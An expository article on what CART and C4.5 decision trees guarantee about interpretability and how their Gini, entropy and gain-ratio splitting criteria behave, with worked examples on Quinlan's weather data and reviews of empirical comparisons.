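# What CART and C4.5 decision trees guarantee about interpretability, and where their splitting criteria fall short

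## What a decision tree is and what its form guarantees

A decision tree is a model that predicts the class of a case by applying a series of simple tests to it. The case might be a patient, with a diagnosis as the class, or a loan application, with "repaid" or "defaulted" as the class. Programs build these trees from past cases whose classes are known. Two of the best-known programs are CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published in 1984, and C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993. Both appear in *Top 10 algorithms in data mining* by Wu, Kumar and colleagues (2007), a list of the field's most influential methods based on a poll of data-mining researchers.

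Researchers commonly call these trees interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can see how the model arrives at a prediction. Part of this claim follows from the form of a tree and so holds for every tree, but the rest depends on the particular tree and its reader, and needs evidence.

### The parts of a tree

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, used a table of 14 Saturday mornings as a teaching example. Each morning is a *case*, i.e. one row of the data. Each row records four *attributes*: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and windy (true or false). It also records a class, which is P if the morning suits some unspecified activity and N if it does not. Quinlan's program ID3 produced this tree from the table:

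```
outlook?
 |-- sunny ----> humidity?
 |                |-- high ----> N
 |                |-- normal --> P
 |-- overcast -> P
 |-- rain -----> windy?
                  |-- true ----> N
                  |-- false ---> P
```

A *split* is a test at a node that divides the node's cases into two or more groups, and this tree has three of them. A *leaf* is an end node, which assigns a class. To classify a new morning, we start at the first node (the *root*), apply its test, follow the matching branch, and repeat until we reach a leaf. The series of test outcomes is the *path*. For example, an overcast, cool morning with normal humidity and no wind, which is not among the 14, is assigned class P after one test. *Depth* is the number of tests on the longest path, here two, and *tree size* is the number of leaves, here five. Some authors count all nodes instead, as Quinlan did when he gave this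 tree's size as eight. The tree never tests temperature, although the table records it for every morning.

When an attribute is numeric, the test compares it with a threshold. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, shows a tree for 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three types, with four measurements per flower. The first test is whether the petal length is below 2.45. The 50 flowers that pass are all Setosa. The second test splits the other 100 by petal width. The leaf for widths below 1.75 labels 54 flowers Versicolour, five of them wrongly, and the leaf for the rest labels 46 Virginica, one of them wrongly. The tree therefore classifies 144 of the 150 flowers correctly, using three leaves and two of the four measurements.

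### Where CART and C4.5 came from

CART and C4.5 both build trees by a procedure that Earl Hunt, Janet Marin and Philip Stone set out in 1966 in their Concept Learning System. If all the cases share a class, the procedure makes a leaf. Otherwise it chooses a test, divides the cases by its outcomes and repeats the process on each group. Statistics already had a similar method. Loh names Automatic Interaction Detection (AID), which James Morgan and John Sonquist published in 1963, as the first algorithm for regression trees, which predict a number. Robert Messenger and Lewis Mandell extended it to predict classes in 1972. Statisticians were slow to take an interest, and one early simulation showed that AID could badly overfit, or fit accidents of the sample that do not recur in new data. CART kept AID's *greedy* search, which takes the best split at the current node without looking ahead, but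 it grows a large tree first and then cuts it back. Loh credits CART with reviving the subject.

Quinlan developed ID3 after Donald Michie challenged him to decide, from features of the position alone, whether the side with the knight would lose a king-and-rook against king-and-knight chess endgame within a fixed number of moves. Hunt's earlier system had looked several levels ahead before choosing a test, which took considerable computation. Quinlan dropped the lookahead and scored each test by the information it yields about the class. He later developed ID3 into C4.5, which he replaced in 1997 with a commercial system, C5.0. C4.5 trees differ most visibly from CART trees in shape, because a CART test always has two outcomes, whereas C4.5 by default gives a categorical attribute one branch for each of its values.

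### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Breiman, one of CART's inventors, wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." He gave them a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Breiman supported the trees' top mark with a story. In the late 1970s he studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and grew a large tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing. He explained it to the state's assembled judges on an overhead projector. One split separated off "District N", where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

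The judges could have given the A+ for at least four different reasons. They could read the model, since every test was on the screen in ordinary words. They could presumably have worked out the predicted delay for a single criminal case by hand. One of them drew a conclusion about the world from a split, and that conclusion may or may not have been correct. The judges may also have understood the tree as a whole, but that is a fact about the judges and would need checking. A tree can have any of the first three properties without the fourth, and it can be readable even if its splits don't reflect causes.

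Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives more exact terms for the first two. A model is *decomposable* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. A tree node can easily meet this standard, as in Lipton's example of a node that represents all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. But the standard also applies to the attributes. A node that tests whether "component 7" is at most 0.31 is just as easy to print and apply, but it fails the standard unless somebody can say what component 7 is. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input to the prediction in reasonable time.

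Lipton noticed that this second definition gives trees two kinds of simulatability, one concerned with the size of the whole model and one with the work of a single prediction, because the total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of one pass from root to leaf. Lipton concluded that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is hard to reconcile with an unconditional A+. More recent authors tend to make interpretability conditional on size. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, call trees comprehensible "provided the trees are small" and use the number of leaves as a stand-in for interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, caps the depth of its trees to make them simulatable, which implies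 that not all trees are.

People can still draw wrong conclusions from a tree. The Colorado split showed that, among the criminal cases that reached that node, those from District N took longer. The judge's explanation was that his colleagues were slow, but more complicated cases or fewer courtrooms in the district could produce the same split. Lipton recounts a similar medical example, in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but it would have been dangerous to treat future asthmatic patients less urgently on that basis.

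Quinlan, who invented ID3 and C4.5, was much less generous than Breiman about whether people can actually understand trees. Gaines, in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, quotes Quinlan's retelling of a case from Michie. ID3 had built a tree for a chess endgame from a complete set of positions. The tree was entirely correct and quick to compute, but chess experts could not understand it; in Michie's phrase, it was "just a total blackout". Quinlan agreed with Michie that such a structure does not count as knowledge. Quinlan (1986), in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, had already warned that accurate trees can be too complex for experts to understand, and a decade later Breslow and Aha (1997), in *Simplifying decision trees*, still found this to be so for many practical tasks. Wu and colleagues offer a partial explanation, that the information about any one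 class is usually scattered over the whole tree. Like Breiman's A+ for trees, these are the judgements of experienced people, not measurements.

### What holds for every tree

The properties below can be established without judgement. They hold for any tree in which each test uses a single attribute and has mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possible value. They do not depend on the data or on how the program chose its splits.

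A case with a known value for every attribute on its path reaches exactly one leaf, because the tree is finite and exactly one outcome applies at each node. Suppose the record of a Saturday morning shows high humidity and no wind but lacks the outlook. Quinlan's method sends the case down all three outlook branches, weighting each by its share of the training cases: 5/14 for sunny, 4/14 for overcast and 5/14 for rain. The sunny branch leads to N and the other two lead to P, so the method predicts P by 9/14 to 5/14, using three leaves instead of one. C4.5 also treats missing values this way. CART uses a substitute test on another attribute, which keeps the case on a single path.

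By definition, a prediction takes at most as many tests as the depth of the tree. This limits the work of tracing any one decision and the number of attribute values to look up.

The leaves of a decision tree are boxes that do not overlap. A test on a numeric attribute keeps the values on one side of a threshold, and a test on a categorical attribute keeps some of its values. A path combines these restrictions, so each leaf is defined by an interval or a set of values for each attribute. With two numeric attributes, as in the iris tree, the leaves can be drawn as rectangles. Repeated tests of one numeric attribute reduce to a single interval. For example, a path on which age is at most 60, over 30 and at most 45 reduces to age over 30 and at most 45. Two leaves cannot share a case because their paths separate at some node, where the outcomes are mutually exclusive. CART can also split on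 weighted sums of attributes, but the leaves of trees built with this option are generally not boxes.

The last guarantee is that rescaling a numeric attribute in a way that preserves order, e.g. changing its units or replacing income by its logarithm, leaves the possible partitions of the training cases unchanged. A threshold separates the cases with values up to it from those with higher values. Rescaling changes the distances between values but not their order, so the same partitions are available. CART and C4.5 score a split by the size of each resulting group and the classes in it, so the scores do not change either.

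An order-preserving change of scale can change how a tree classifies new cases, as Galili and Meilijson (2016) pointed out in *Splitting matters*. In their example, the training cases have the values 1, 2 and 10, and the first two belong to one class and the third to another. A program that puts the threshold halfway between the neighbouring values 2 and 10 puts it at 6. Squaring the attribute first turns the values into 1, 4 and 100 and puts the threshold at 52. A new case with the value 7 is above the first threshold but below the second, because its square is 49. The two trees therefore classify it differently, although they classify the training cases identically. The rpart package, a common implementation of CART, uses midpoints, so it has this problem. J48, an implementation of C4.5, puts the threshold at the lower of the two observed values, so an order-preserving change of scale doesn't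 affect how it classifies new cases.

The choice of scale can affect only cases that fall in the gap around a threshold, and this gap shrinks with more data. For an evenly spread attribute with one clean boundary, Galili and Meilijson put the error from a midpoint threshold at about 4% when 10 cases determine the split and about 0.4% when 100 do. Scale is most likely to matter far down a large tree, where nodes often hold only a few cases.

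### A tree with a million leaves

None of these guarantees limits the size of a tree. If every test has two outcomes, a tree of depth *d* has at least *d* + 1 leaves and at most 2^*d*, because each level can double the number. At depth 20, that is between 21 and 1,048,576 leaves. Tests with more outcomes raise the maximum. The Saturday tree, for example, has five leaves at depth two, where two-outcome tests would allow at most four.

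Suppose a single numeric attribute takes the whole numbers from 1 to 1,048,576, and each test halves the remaining range. After 20 tests, one value is left, and it gets its own leaf. Each case reaches exactly one leaf, every prediction takes 20 tests, the leaves are intervals that do not overlap, and rescaling the attribute does not change the partitions of the training cases. If neighbouring leaves carry unrelated classes, the tree is a lookup table with about a million entries. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable if judged by path length, but not by total size. At five seconds per test, a person could trace one prediction in under two minutes, but reading every test in the tree once would take about 61 days without a break.

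The number of training cases also limits the size of a CART tree. Every leaf holds at least one case, so a tree with a million leaves needs at least a million cases. Much smaller trees are already awkward. Quinlan (1996), in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, ran C4.5 on 20 standard data sets and found that the average size of the pruned trees ranged from 7 for a set of 57 labour contracts to 2,328 for a set of printed letters. Even if the larger figure counts all nodes, not just leaves, a tree of that size with two-way tests would have more than 1,100 leaves, which can fit within a depth of 11.

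## How CART and C4.5 choose each split

A tree's size depends on its tests, which CART and C4.5 choose one at a time. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes greedy methods such as CART as still the most widely used way to learn decision trees. CART and C4.5 differ in their scoring formula and in the tests they consider. On the small example below, the difference in tests considered changes the tree much more than the difference in scoring formula.

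### The growing loop

Both programs follow Hunt's procedure with a scoring step added. Starting with all the training cases at the root, they do the following at each node:

1. If the cases all share a class, or a stopping rule applies, make the node a leaf and label it with its most common class.
2. Otherwise, list the candidate tests on every attribute.
3. Score each candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the best score and divide the cases by its outcomes.
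5. Repeat from step 1 on each resulting group.

The choice at a node depends only on the cases that reach it, so the order in which the program visits the nodes does not matter. The program never goes back to change a split based on what happens further down the tree.

For a numeric attribute, the candidate splits are thresholds. Utrecht University's lecture notes *Classification Trees* (2021) give an example with ten past loan applicants, of whom five repaid and five defaulted. Their incomes take eight distinct values, from 24,000 to 58,000. All thresholds between two neighbouring values divide the applicants the same way, so only the seven midpoints need scoring. In general, *n* cases give at most *n* − 1 candidates per numeric attribute.

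Some of these thresholds can be skipped. Quinlan cites a proof by Usama Fayyad and Keki Irani that, for criteria such as information gain, the best threshold never falls between two neighbouring values whose cases all belong to one class. The applicants earning 40,000, 52,000 and 58,000 all repaid, and those earning 24,000 and 27,000 both defaulted, so the two thresholds within the first group and the one within the second don't need scoring. That leaves four of the seven.

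For a categorical attribute, C4.5 by default scores only one test, which has a branch for each category. CART has to consider every way of sorting the categories into two groups. There are 2^*K* ways to choose which of *K* categories go left. Two of these leave one side empty, and the rest form mirror-image pairs that describe the same split, so 2^(*K*−1) − 1 splits remain. That is 3 splits for three categories, 511 for ten and about 563 trillion for fifty.

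When there are only two classes, CART can avoid most of this work by sorting the categories by the share of their cases in one class and then treating them like the values of a numeric attribute. Breiman and his co-authors showed in their 1984 book that the best of the *K* − 1 splits along that order is also the best of all the groupings, so fifty categories need only 49 scores. This shortcut does not work in general with three or more classes.

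The numeric search also takes little computation. Sorting *n* values takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*. The program can then go through the sorted list case by case, updating the class counts on each side instead of recounting each group. With *p* attributes, the root takes on the order of *p* × *n* log *n* steps. The nodes at any one depth hold at most *n* cases between them, so no later level takes more steps than the root. The total therefore grows with the depth of the tree, not with the number of possible trees.

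### Gini impurity, entropy and gain

To score a test, the programs need a measure of how mixed a group of cases is. *Impurity* is a number that is zero when all the cases share a class and largest when the classes are equally common. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the proportions of the classes in the group, the two usual measures are:

```
Gini impurity = 1 - (p1² + p2² + ...)
Entropy       = -(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ...)
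```

CART normally uses *Gini impurity*, the probability that two cases drawn at random with replacement from the group have different classes. With two classes, its maximum is 0.5. Some sources, including one from Utrecht University, give the two-class version as p₁p₂, which is half as large. This halves every score but doesn't change the ranking of the tests.

C4.5 uses *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to state the class of a case from the group. With two equally common classes, entropy is one bit, as for a fair coin toss. If one class is much more common than the other, the average over many cases falls below one bit, because a good code can use shorter messages for more common outcomes.

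The score of a test is its *gain*, which is the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of the groups that the test produces, weighted by their size:

```
gain = I(node) - [ (n1/n) I(group 1) + (n2/n) I(group 2) + ... ]
```

When I is entropy, this is *information gain*. By default, C4.5 divides the information gain by a measure of how finely the test splits the cases, which gives the gain ratio.

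In the loan example, half the applicants defaulted, so the Gini impurity at the root is 0.5. An income threshold of 36,000 puts three applicants above it, all of whom repaid, and seven below it, five of whom defaulted. The weighted impurity falls to 0.286, a gain of 0.214, and no other income threshold gains more than 0.125. Splitting on gender gains only 0.020, because three of the five men and two of the five women defaulted.

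### The weather data worked through

The following are the 14 Saturday mornings behind Quinlan's tree in the previous section. Nine are in class P and five in class N.

| Morning | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | hot | high | false | N |
| 2 | sunny | hot | high | true | N |
| 3 | overcast | hot | high | false | P |
| 4 | rain | mild | high | false | P |
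| 5 | rain | cool | normal | false | P |
| 6 | rain | cool | normal | true | N |
| 7 | overcast | cool | normal | true | P |
| 8 | sunny | mild | high | false | N |
| 9 | sunny | cool | normal | false | P |
| 10 | rain | mild | normal | false | P |
| 11 | sunny | mild | normal | true | P |
| 12 | overcast | mild | high | true | P |
| 13 | overcast | hot | normal | false | P |
| 14 | rain | mild | high | true | N |

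The entropy at the root is −(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14), or 0.940 bits. Splitting on outlook, with one branch per category, gives five sunny mornings (two P, three N), four overcast mornings (all P) and five rainy ones (three P, two N). The sunny and rainy groups each have an entropy of 0.971 and the overcast group has an entropy of zero. The weighted average is 10/14 × 0.971, or 0.694, so outlook gains 0.247 bits. Humidity gains 0.152, windy 0.048 and temperature 0.029. (Teaching notes such as those of the University of Auckland give 0.246 and 0.151 for the first two, a difference that comes from rounding before subtracting.)

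Outlook therefore goes at the root, and the overcast branch is already a leaf. Among the five sunny mornings, humidity separates the classes perfectly and gains the full 0.971 bits, compared with 0.571 for temperature and 0.020 for windy. Among the five rainy mornings, windy separates the classes perfectly, which completes the five-leaf tree.

CART has eight candidate splits at the root instead of four, because the values of outlook and temperature can each be divided into two groups in three ways. The next table shows each split's gain by Gini impurity and by entropy, and the drop in errors when each group is labelled with its most common class.

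| Test at the root | Gini gain | Information gain | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast or not | 0.102 | 0.226 | 0 |
| humidity high or normal | 0.092 | 0.152 | 1 |
| sunny or not | 0.066 | 0.102 | 1 |
| windy or not | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0 |
| hot or not | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0 |
| cool or not | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0 |
| rain or not | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0 |
| mild or not | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

Gini impurity at the root is 1 − (9/14)² − (5/14)², or 0.459. The test for an overcast morning leaves a pure group of four and an evenly mixed group of ten. Its weighted impurity is 0.357, the lowest of the eight tests and slightly below that of humidity. Entropy ranks all eight tests in the same order.

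CART then has ten mornings to deal with, five from each class. Asking whether the morning is sunny or rainy gains only 0.020 at this point, whereas humidity gains 0.180, so CART splits on humidity. If it continues until every leaf is pure, it produces this tree:

```
overcast?
 |-- yes --> P
 |-- no ---> humidity?
              |-- high ----> outlook?
              |               |-- sunny --> N
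              |               |-- rain ---> windy?
              |                              |-- true ---> N
              |                              |-- false --> P
              |-- normal --> windy?
                              |-- false --> P
                              |-- true ---> outlook?
```

|-- sunny --> P

|-- rain ---> N
```

This tree has seven leaves and a depth of four, while C4.5's has five leaves and a depth of two. Using entropy instead of Gini impurity would not have helped, since humidity also has the highest information gain among the ten mornings. The extra leaves come from the combination of two-way tests and greedy search. A tree of two-way tests could also classify all 14 mornings with five leaves by separating sunny from rainy right after the overcast test, but the program does not choose that split because its immediate gain is so small.

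Mingers (1989), in *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Measures for Decision-Tree Induction*, worried that two-way tests make trees harder to read, because they lead to deep trees that test the same attribute repeatedly and because the groups of categories may mean nothing to an expert. His example is a set of rules for expense claims that differ between a company's five departments, where one branch per department gives a smaller and clearer tree than a series of arbitrary groupings. But in his own experiments on four data sets, two-way tests produced slightly fewer leaves before pruning, so their effect on tree size evidently depends on the data.

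### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Gini impurity and entropy can rank tests that an error count leaves tied, even though counting the errors a test removes is the obvious way to score it when a tree's purpose is to classify cases correctly. The last column of the table of root tests gives these error counts. Six of the eight tests remove no errors, and the other two remove one each. The test with the highest Gini and information gain is among the six, because the ten mornings that are not overcast contain five of each class, so any label for them is wrong five times, as often as before the split.

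Utrecht University gives a cleaner example with 800 cases, 400 from each class. One test divides them into groups of (300, 100) and (100, 300), counting the cases from each class. Another divides them into (200, 400) and (200, 0). Both tests leave 200 errors, or 25%, but the second produces a pure group of 200 cases that needs no further splitting, and all its errors are in the other group. The weighted Gini impurity is 0.375 after the first test and 3/4 × 0.444, or 0.333, after the second, so Gini ranks the second higher. Entropy does too, with gains of 0.189 and 0.311 bits. Preferring the pure group is a judgement that it is a more promising start, and it doesn't guarantee that the better final tree begins with the second test.

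A more serious problem is that the error rate can miss a useful split. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and that a test divides them into two groups of 500, with five defaults in one group and 95 in the other. The default rates are 1% and 19%, so a lender would want to know which group an applicant belongs to. But "repaid" is the most common class in both groups, so the tree makes 100 errors both before and after the split. Measured by error rate, the test is no better than a random split. Its Gini gain is small but positive, at 0.016.

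The reason lies in the shape of the impurity function. Take two classes, and let φ(p) be the impurity of a group in which a proportion p of the cases belongs to the first class. A test sends a share w_L of the cases to the left, where the proportion is p_L, and a share w_R to the right, where it is p_R. Since the test only moves cases around, the proportion at the node is the weighted average of the two:

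```
p    = w_L p_L + w_R p_R
gain = φ(p) - [ w_L φ(p_L) + w_R φ(p_R) ]
```

On a graph of φ, the expression in square brackets is the height at p of the straight line joining the points on the curve at p_L and p_R. The gain is the vertical distance from that line up to the curve at p. If φ is *concave*, meaning that no such line rises above the curve, the gain cannot be negative. If φ is *strictly* concave, the line lies below the curve everywhere between its endpoints, so the gain is zero only when p_L equals p_R, in which case the test provides no information about the class.

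Gini impurity and entropy are both strictly concave. The error rate, min(p, 1 − p), is concave but not strictly so, because its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at p = 1/2. When both groups have the same most common class, p_L and p_R fall on the same straight line of the graph, so the gain is zero however far apart the two proportions are. This happened with the borrowers, and it happens most often when one class is much more common than the other. A greedy program compares splits only by their immediate gain, so it cannot make use of progress that the measure scores as zero.

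For Gini impurity with two classes, the gain simplifies to 2 × w_L × w_R × (p_L − p_R)², so a test scores well if its two groups are similar in size and differ greatly in class proportions. At the root of the weather tree, the overcast test scores only slightly higher than humidity. The overcast test has the larger difference in the proportion of class P (100% against 50%, compared with 86% against 43% for humidity), but humidity nearly matches its score because it divides the mornings seven and seven.

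Bourel (2026), in *A Bregman Perspective on Classification and Regression Trees*, shows that this is one instance of a general rule. A *Bregman divergence* measures how far apart two points are by the gap, at one point, between a convex function and its tangent drawn at the other. Bourel proves that the gain of a split is always the weighted average divergence of the groups' class proportions from those of the node. If the convex function is the sum of squared proportions, the divergence is a squared distance and the gain is the Gini gain. If the convex function is the sum of p log p, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the gain is information gain. Other convex functions give the criteria that regression trees use for counts or for squared error.

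Expressing the splitting criteria through strictly convex, smooth functions makes it easier to see what they have in common and gives a lower bound on the gain when two groups differ by a known amount. This framework excludes the error rate, which does not meet both conditions. It also does not establish which convex function leads to the best tree, because it concerns one split at a time.

### Where Gini and entropy disagree

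Gini impurity and entropy have similar curves. If we double the two-class Gini impurity so that both have a maximum of 1, they never differ by more than about 0.11. Their shapes differ mainly near the ends, where entropy bends much more sharply, so making a nearly pure group purer reduces entropy relatively more than it reduces Gini impurity. In the weather data, the overcast test's information gain is 49% higher than humidity's, but its Gini gain is only 11% higher.

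Gini gain and information gain can rank the same splits differently. Suppose one test splits the earlier 800 cases evenly into (300, 100) and (100, 300), and another splits them into (400, 250) and (0, 150). The Gini gain is 0.125 for the first and 0.115 for the second, so CART would choose the even split. The information gains are 0.189 and 0.219 bits, so a program using entropy would choose the split with the pure group.

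Breiman (1996), in *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, found that with more than two classes, Gini and entropy also differ in which division of the cases into two groups they would score highest if any division were possible. In an example with 100 cases in four classes of 40, 30, 20 and 10, one test separates the class of 40 from the rest. Another puts the classes of 40 and 10 in one group and the classes of 30 and 20 in the other, so that each group has 50 cases. The Gini gain is higher for the first test (0.333 against 0.300), while the information gain is higher for the second (1.000 bits against 0.971). When each class goes entirely to one side, the information gain equals the entropy of the two group sizes, which is largest when they are equal. Someone who wants an early leaf for the biggest class might prefer the tree that Gini produces here, but neither choice is better in general.

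Such disagreements seem to be rare. A formal comparison from 2004 found them in about 2% of the situations it considered, which would explain why experiments on real data had not shown either Gini or information gain to be better.

### Whether the measure matters at all

Mingers compared ten ways of scoring candidate splits, including Gini, gain ratio and a measure that always ranks attributes in the same order as information gain. He added a control in which the program picked attributes at random. He used four data sets, covering business students' degree results, breast cancer recurrence, iris types and the digits on a faulty display, and repeated each comparison on nine random divisions into training and test cases. Before pruning, the random trees had roughly twice as many leaves as the others. He found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the methods after pruning, and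 concluded that random selection produces trees just as accurate as those built with a measure.

Mingers argued that a fully grown tree classifies all its training cases correctly whatever order the tests come in, so a good measure makes the tree smaller but not more accurate. If this were right, concavity would matter only for the size of unpruned trees.

Buntine and Niblett (1992), in *A Further Comparison of Splitting Rules for Decision-Tree Induction*, suspected a flaw in Mingers's experiment. Mingers had pruned by producing a series of smaller trees and choosing the one with the fewest errors on the test cases, then reported that tree's error on the same cases. This makes every method look better than it is, and the effect may be largest where there is most to prune. Buntine and Niblett kept a separate set of cases for pruning, used 12 data sets, and repeated each comparison 20 times.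 The table gives six of their results for pruned trees.

| Data set | Error, Gini | Error, information gain | Error, random | Leaves, Gini | Leaves, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 5.0 | 34.0 |
| Mushrooms | 1.4% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 12.4 | 48.7 |
| Votes in Congress | 4.5% | 4.6% | 12.4% | 5.1 | 15.9 |
| Iris | 5.0% | 4.9% | 14.2% | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Faulty digits | 33.8% | 32.9% | 38.2% | 13.3 | 19.4 |
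| Breast cancer | 28.7% | 28.5% | 29.7% | 10.2 | 25.4 |

Random selection was significantly worse than Gini on 11 of the 12 data sets. The exception was breast cancer, where even the best trees had learned very little compared with always predicting the more common class, which gives an error of 29.7%. Gini and information gain were statistically indistinguishable. When Buntine and Niblett repeated Mingers's procedure, which used the same cases for both pruning and testing, they got results roughly like his. This is strong evidence that the procedure produced most of his surprising finding.

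Liu and White (1994), in *The Importance of Attribute Selection Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, also questioned Mingers's statistical analysis. They pointed out that in his own figures for pruned trees, random selection had a higher error than all ten measures on three of the four data sets. On breast cancer, for example, its error was 27.5%, against 21.5% to 25.4% for the measures. They suspected that he had analysed only the averages, when comparing the methods on each division of the data would have been more sensitive.

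Liu and White also worked out why random selection fails, using artificial data in which they controlled which attributes carried information. Each data set had 100 cases split equally between two classes, with one informative attribute and between one and 80 noise attributes. With one noise attribute, trees built using information gain classified 78.0% of cases correctly, and those built using random selection 77.0%. With 80, accuracy fell only to 75.6% for information gain but to 52.7% for random selection, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

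They traced this to two causes. First, the random trees tested the informative attribute less often as the number of noise attributes grew. With 80 noise attributes, fewer than two cases in 100 passed through a test of the informative one. Second, when a random tree did test it, the tree had often already split on noise nearer the root. Pruning works upwards from the leaves, and Liu and White's version stops at the first test with a significant relation to the class. A useless test above that point stays in the tree, having already divided the cases into smaller and less reliable groups.

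The penalty for random selection is much smaller when most attributes are useful. With 11 equally informative attributes, random selection reached 76.6% and information gain 77.8%. With ten attributes of varying usefulness, the figures were 82.4% and 86.6%, and the average path had 3.9 tests under random selection and 2.6 under information gain. This fits Buntine and Niblett's results for the faulty digits, where all seven attributes, one for each segment of the display, are relevant.

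So a program needs a criterion that picks out informative attributes, but on this evidence, choosing between Gini and information gain makes little difference to accuracy. A sensible criterion helps the reader more than one would expect from the error figures. On the thyroid data, the random tree has 34 leaves instead of five, and many of its tests have nothing to do with the disease.

### The same loop with questions in ordinary language

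The loop needs only a supply of tests and a way to score them, so it can also work without a table of attributes. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) uses it to classify texts, such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Each node holds a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, and a large language model answers it for every text that reaches the node. The method scores the question by the weighted Gini impurity of the "yes" and "no" groups, as CART would.

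It cannot list every possible question, however, so it starts with a generic one about whether the example belongs to the positive class, without defining that class. The language model is then given correctly and incorrectly classified texts, describes what distinguishes them, and revises the question. After 10 or 20 revisions, the method keeps the question with the lowest impurity. On descriptions of possible tuberculosis cases, the best version classified 82.3% of test texts correctly, compared with 78.8% for a CART tree built on word frequencies. The same settings averaged only 72.8% across four language models.

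The questions are easier to read than a threshold on the frequency of a word, but Grari and colleagues find only the best of the few questions they tried, whereas CART finds the best of all its candidate splits at a node. The answers are also harder to check. A person can tell whether an income is below 36,000 without consulting the program, but whether a text counts as a "yes" depends on the language model's answer, which may be wrong or inconsistent. A person can therefore no longer work out the prediction with certainty by reading the path.

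## Why the criteria favour attributes with many values

Scoring tests by impurity produces much better trees than picking tests at random, but an attribute's score tends to rise with the number of values it can take, as well as with how closely it is related to the class. This is the best-known form of *selection bias*, a criterion's tendency to prefer some attributes for reasons other than their relation to the class. The bias matters most to people who read a tree to learn which attributes are important, because a useless attribute can end up at the root.

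### A case number at the root

If someone leaves the case number in the table of 14 Saturday mornings and the program treats it as a categorical attribute, a split on it makes 14 groups of one morning each. Every group is pure, so entropy falls from 0.940 bits to zero, an information gain of 0.940 bits. Outlook, the best of the real attributes, gains only 0.247 bits, so the program splits on the case number. The resulting tree has 14 leaves at depth one and makes no errors on the training cases, but it has no branch for a fifteenth morning.

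Analysts normally remove case numbers, but postcodes, dates and ages in years cause a milder form of the same problem. Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, uses a survey of 1,473 Indonesian women to predict whether a woman uses contraception. On the full data, the number of children has the highest information gain, at 0.113 bits, while age has a gain of only 0.045. When Harris drew ten of the women at random, age had the highest gain, at 0.771 bits. The ten women had eight different ages, so most of the groups held a single woman and were automatically pure.

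C4.5's correction is to divide the gain by the *split information*, which is the entropy of the group sizes:

```
split information = -[ (n1/n) log2(n1/n) + (n2/n) log2(n2/n) + ... ]
gain ratio        = information gain / split information
```

Split information is the average number of bits needed to state which group a case falls into, regardless of its class. It is 1 for two equal groups, 2 for four and log₂ *k* for *k*, so a test with many branches needs a higher information gain to get the same gain ratio. The figures at the root for the weather data are as follows.

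| Attribute | Branches | Information gain | Split information | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | 14 | 0.940 | 3.807 | 0.247 |
| Outlook | 3 | 0.247 | 1.577 | 0.156 |
| Humidity | 2 | 0.152 | 1.000 | 0.152 |
| Windy | 2 | 0.048 | 0.985 | 0.049 |
| Temperature | 3 | 0.029 | 1.557 | 0.019 |

The case number still scores highest, though its score falls from nearly four times that of outlook to about 1.6 times. The logarithm grows too slowly to remove this lead in such a small table. If every morning appeared five times, giving 70 cases, the case number's gain ratio would fall to 0.153, just below outlook's.

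In Harris's sample of ten women, the gain ratio narrowly changes the choice from age (0.264) to education (0.268). The number of children, the best attribute on the full data, scores only 0.195 because it also takes eight different values among the ten women. Education is also a poor choice, since it gains about as little as age on the full data (0.044 bits).

### Very uneven splits

Dividing the gain by split information creates a new problem, because a split information close to zero can give a nearly worthless test a high score. For example, with 1,000 cases, 500 from each class, a test that separates one case from the other 999 gains about 0.001 bits. Because nearly all the cases fall into one group, its split information is only 0.0114 bits, and its gain ratio is about 0.088. A second test divides the cases into two groups of 500, one with about 315 cases from the first class and the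 other with about 185. It gains about 0.05 bits, roughly 50 times as much. But its split information is 1 bit, so its gain ratio is also about 0.05, which is lower than the first test's.

To prevent this, C4.5 calculates the average information gain of all the tests at the node, discards the tests below that average, and picks the one with the highest gain ratio from the rest. If the two tests above were the only candidates, the average would be about 0.026 bits, and C4.5 would discard the test that isolates a single case.

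C4.5's requirement that a test have at least average gain doesn't exclude attributes with many values, because their gain is inflated. In the weather data, the requirement makes the problem worse. Including the case number raises the average gain of the five attributes to 0.283 bits, which is more than the gain of outlook, the next highest, so only the case number remains. One of C4.5's stopping rules also requires, by default, that at least two branches of a test receive two or more cases each. This excludes the case number when it is treated as categorical, and the test that isolates one case, but not an attribute whose values each occur two or three times.

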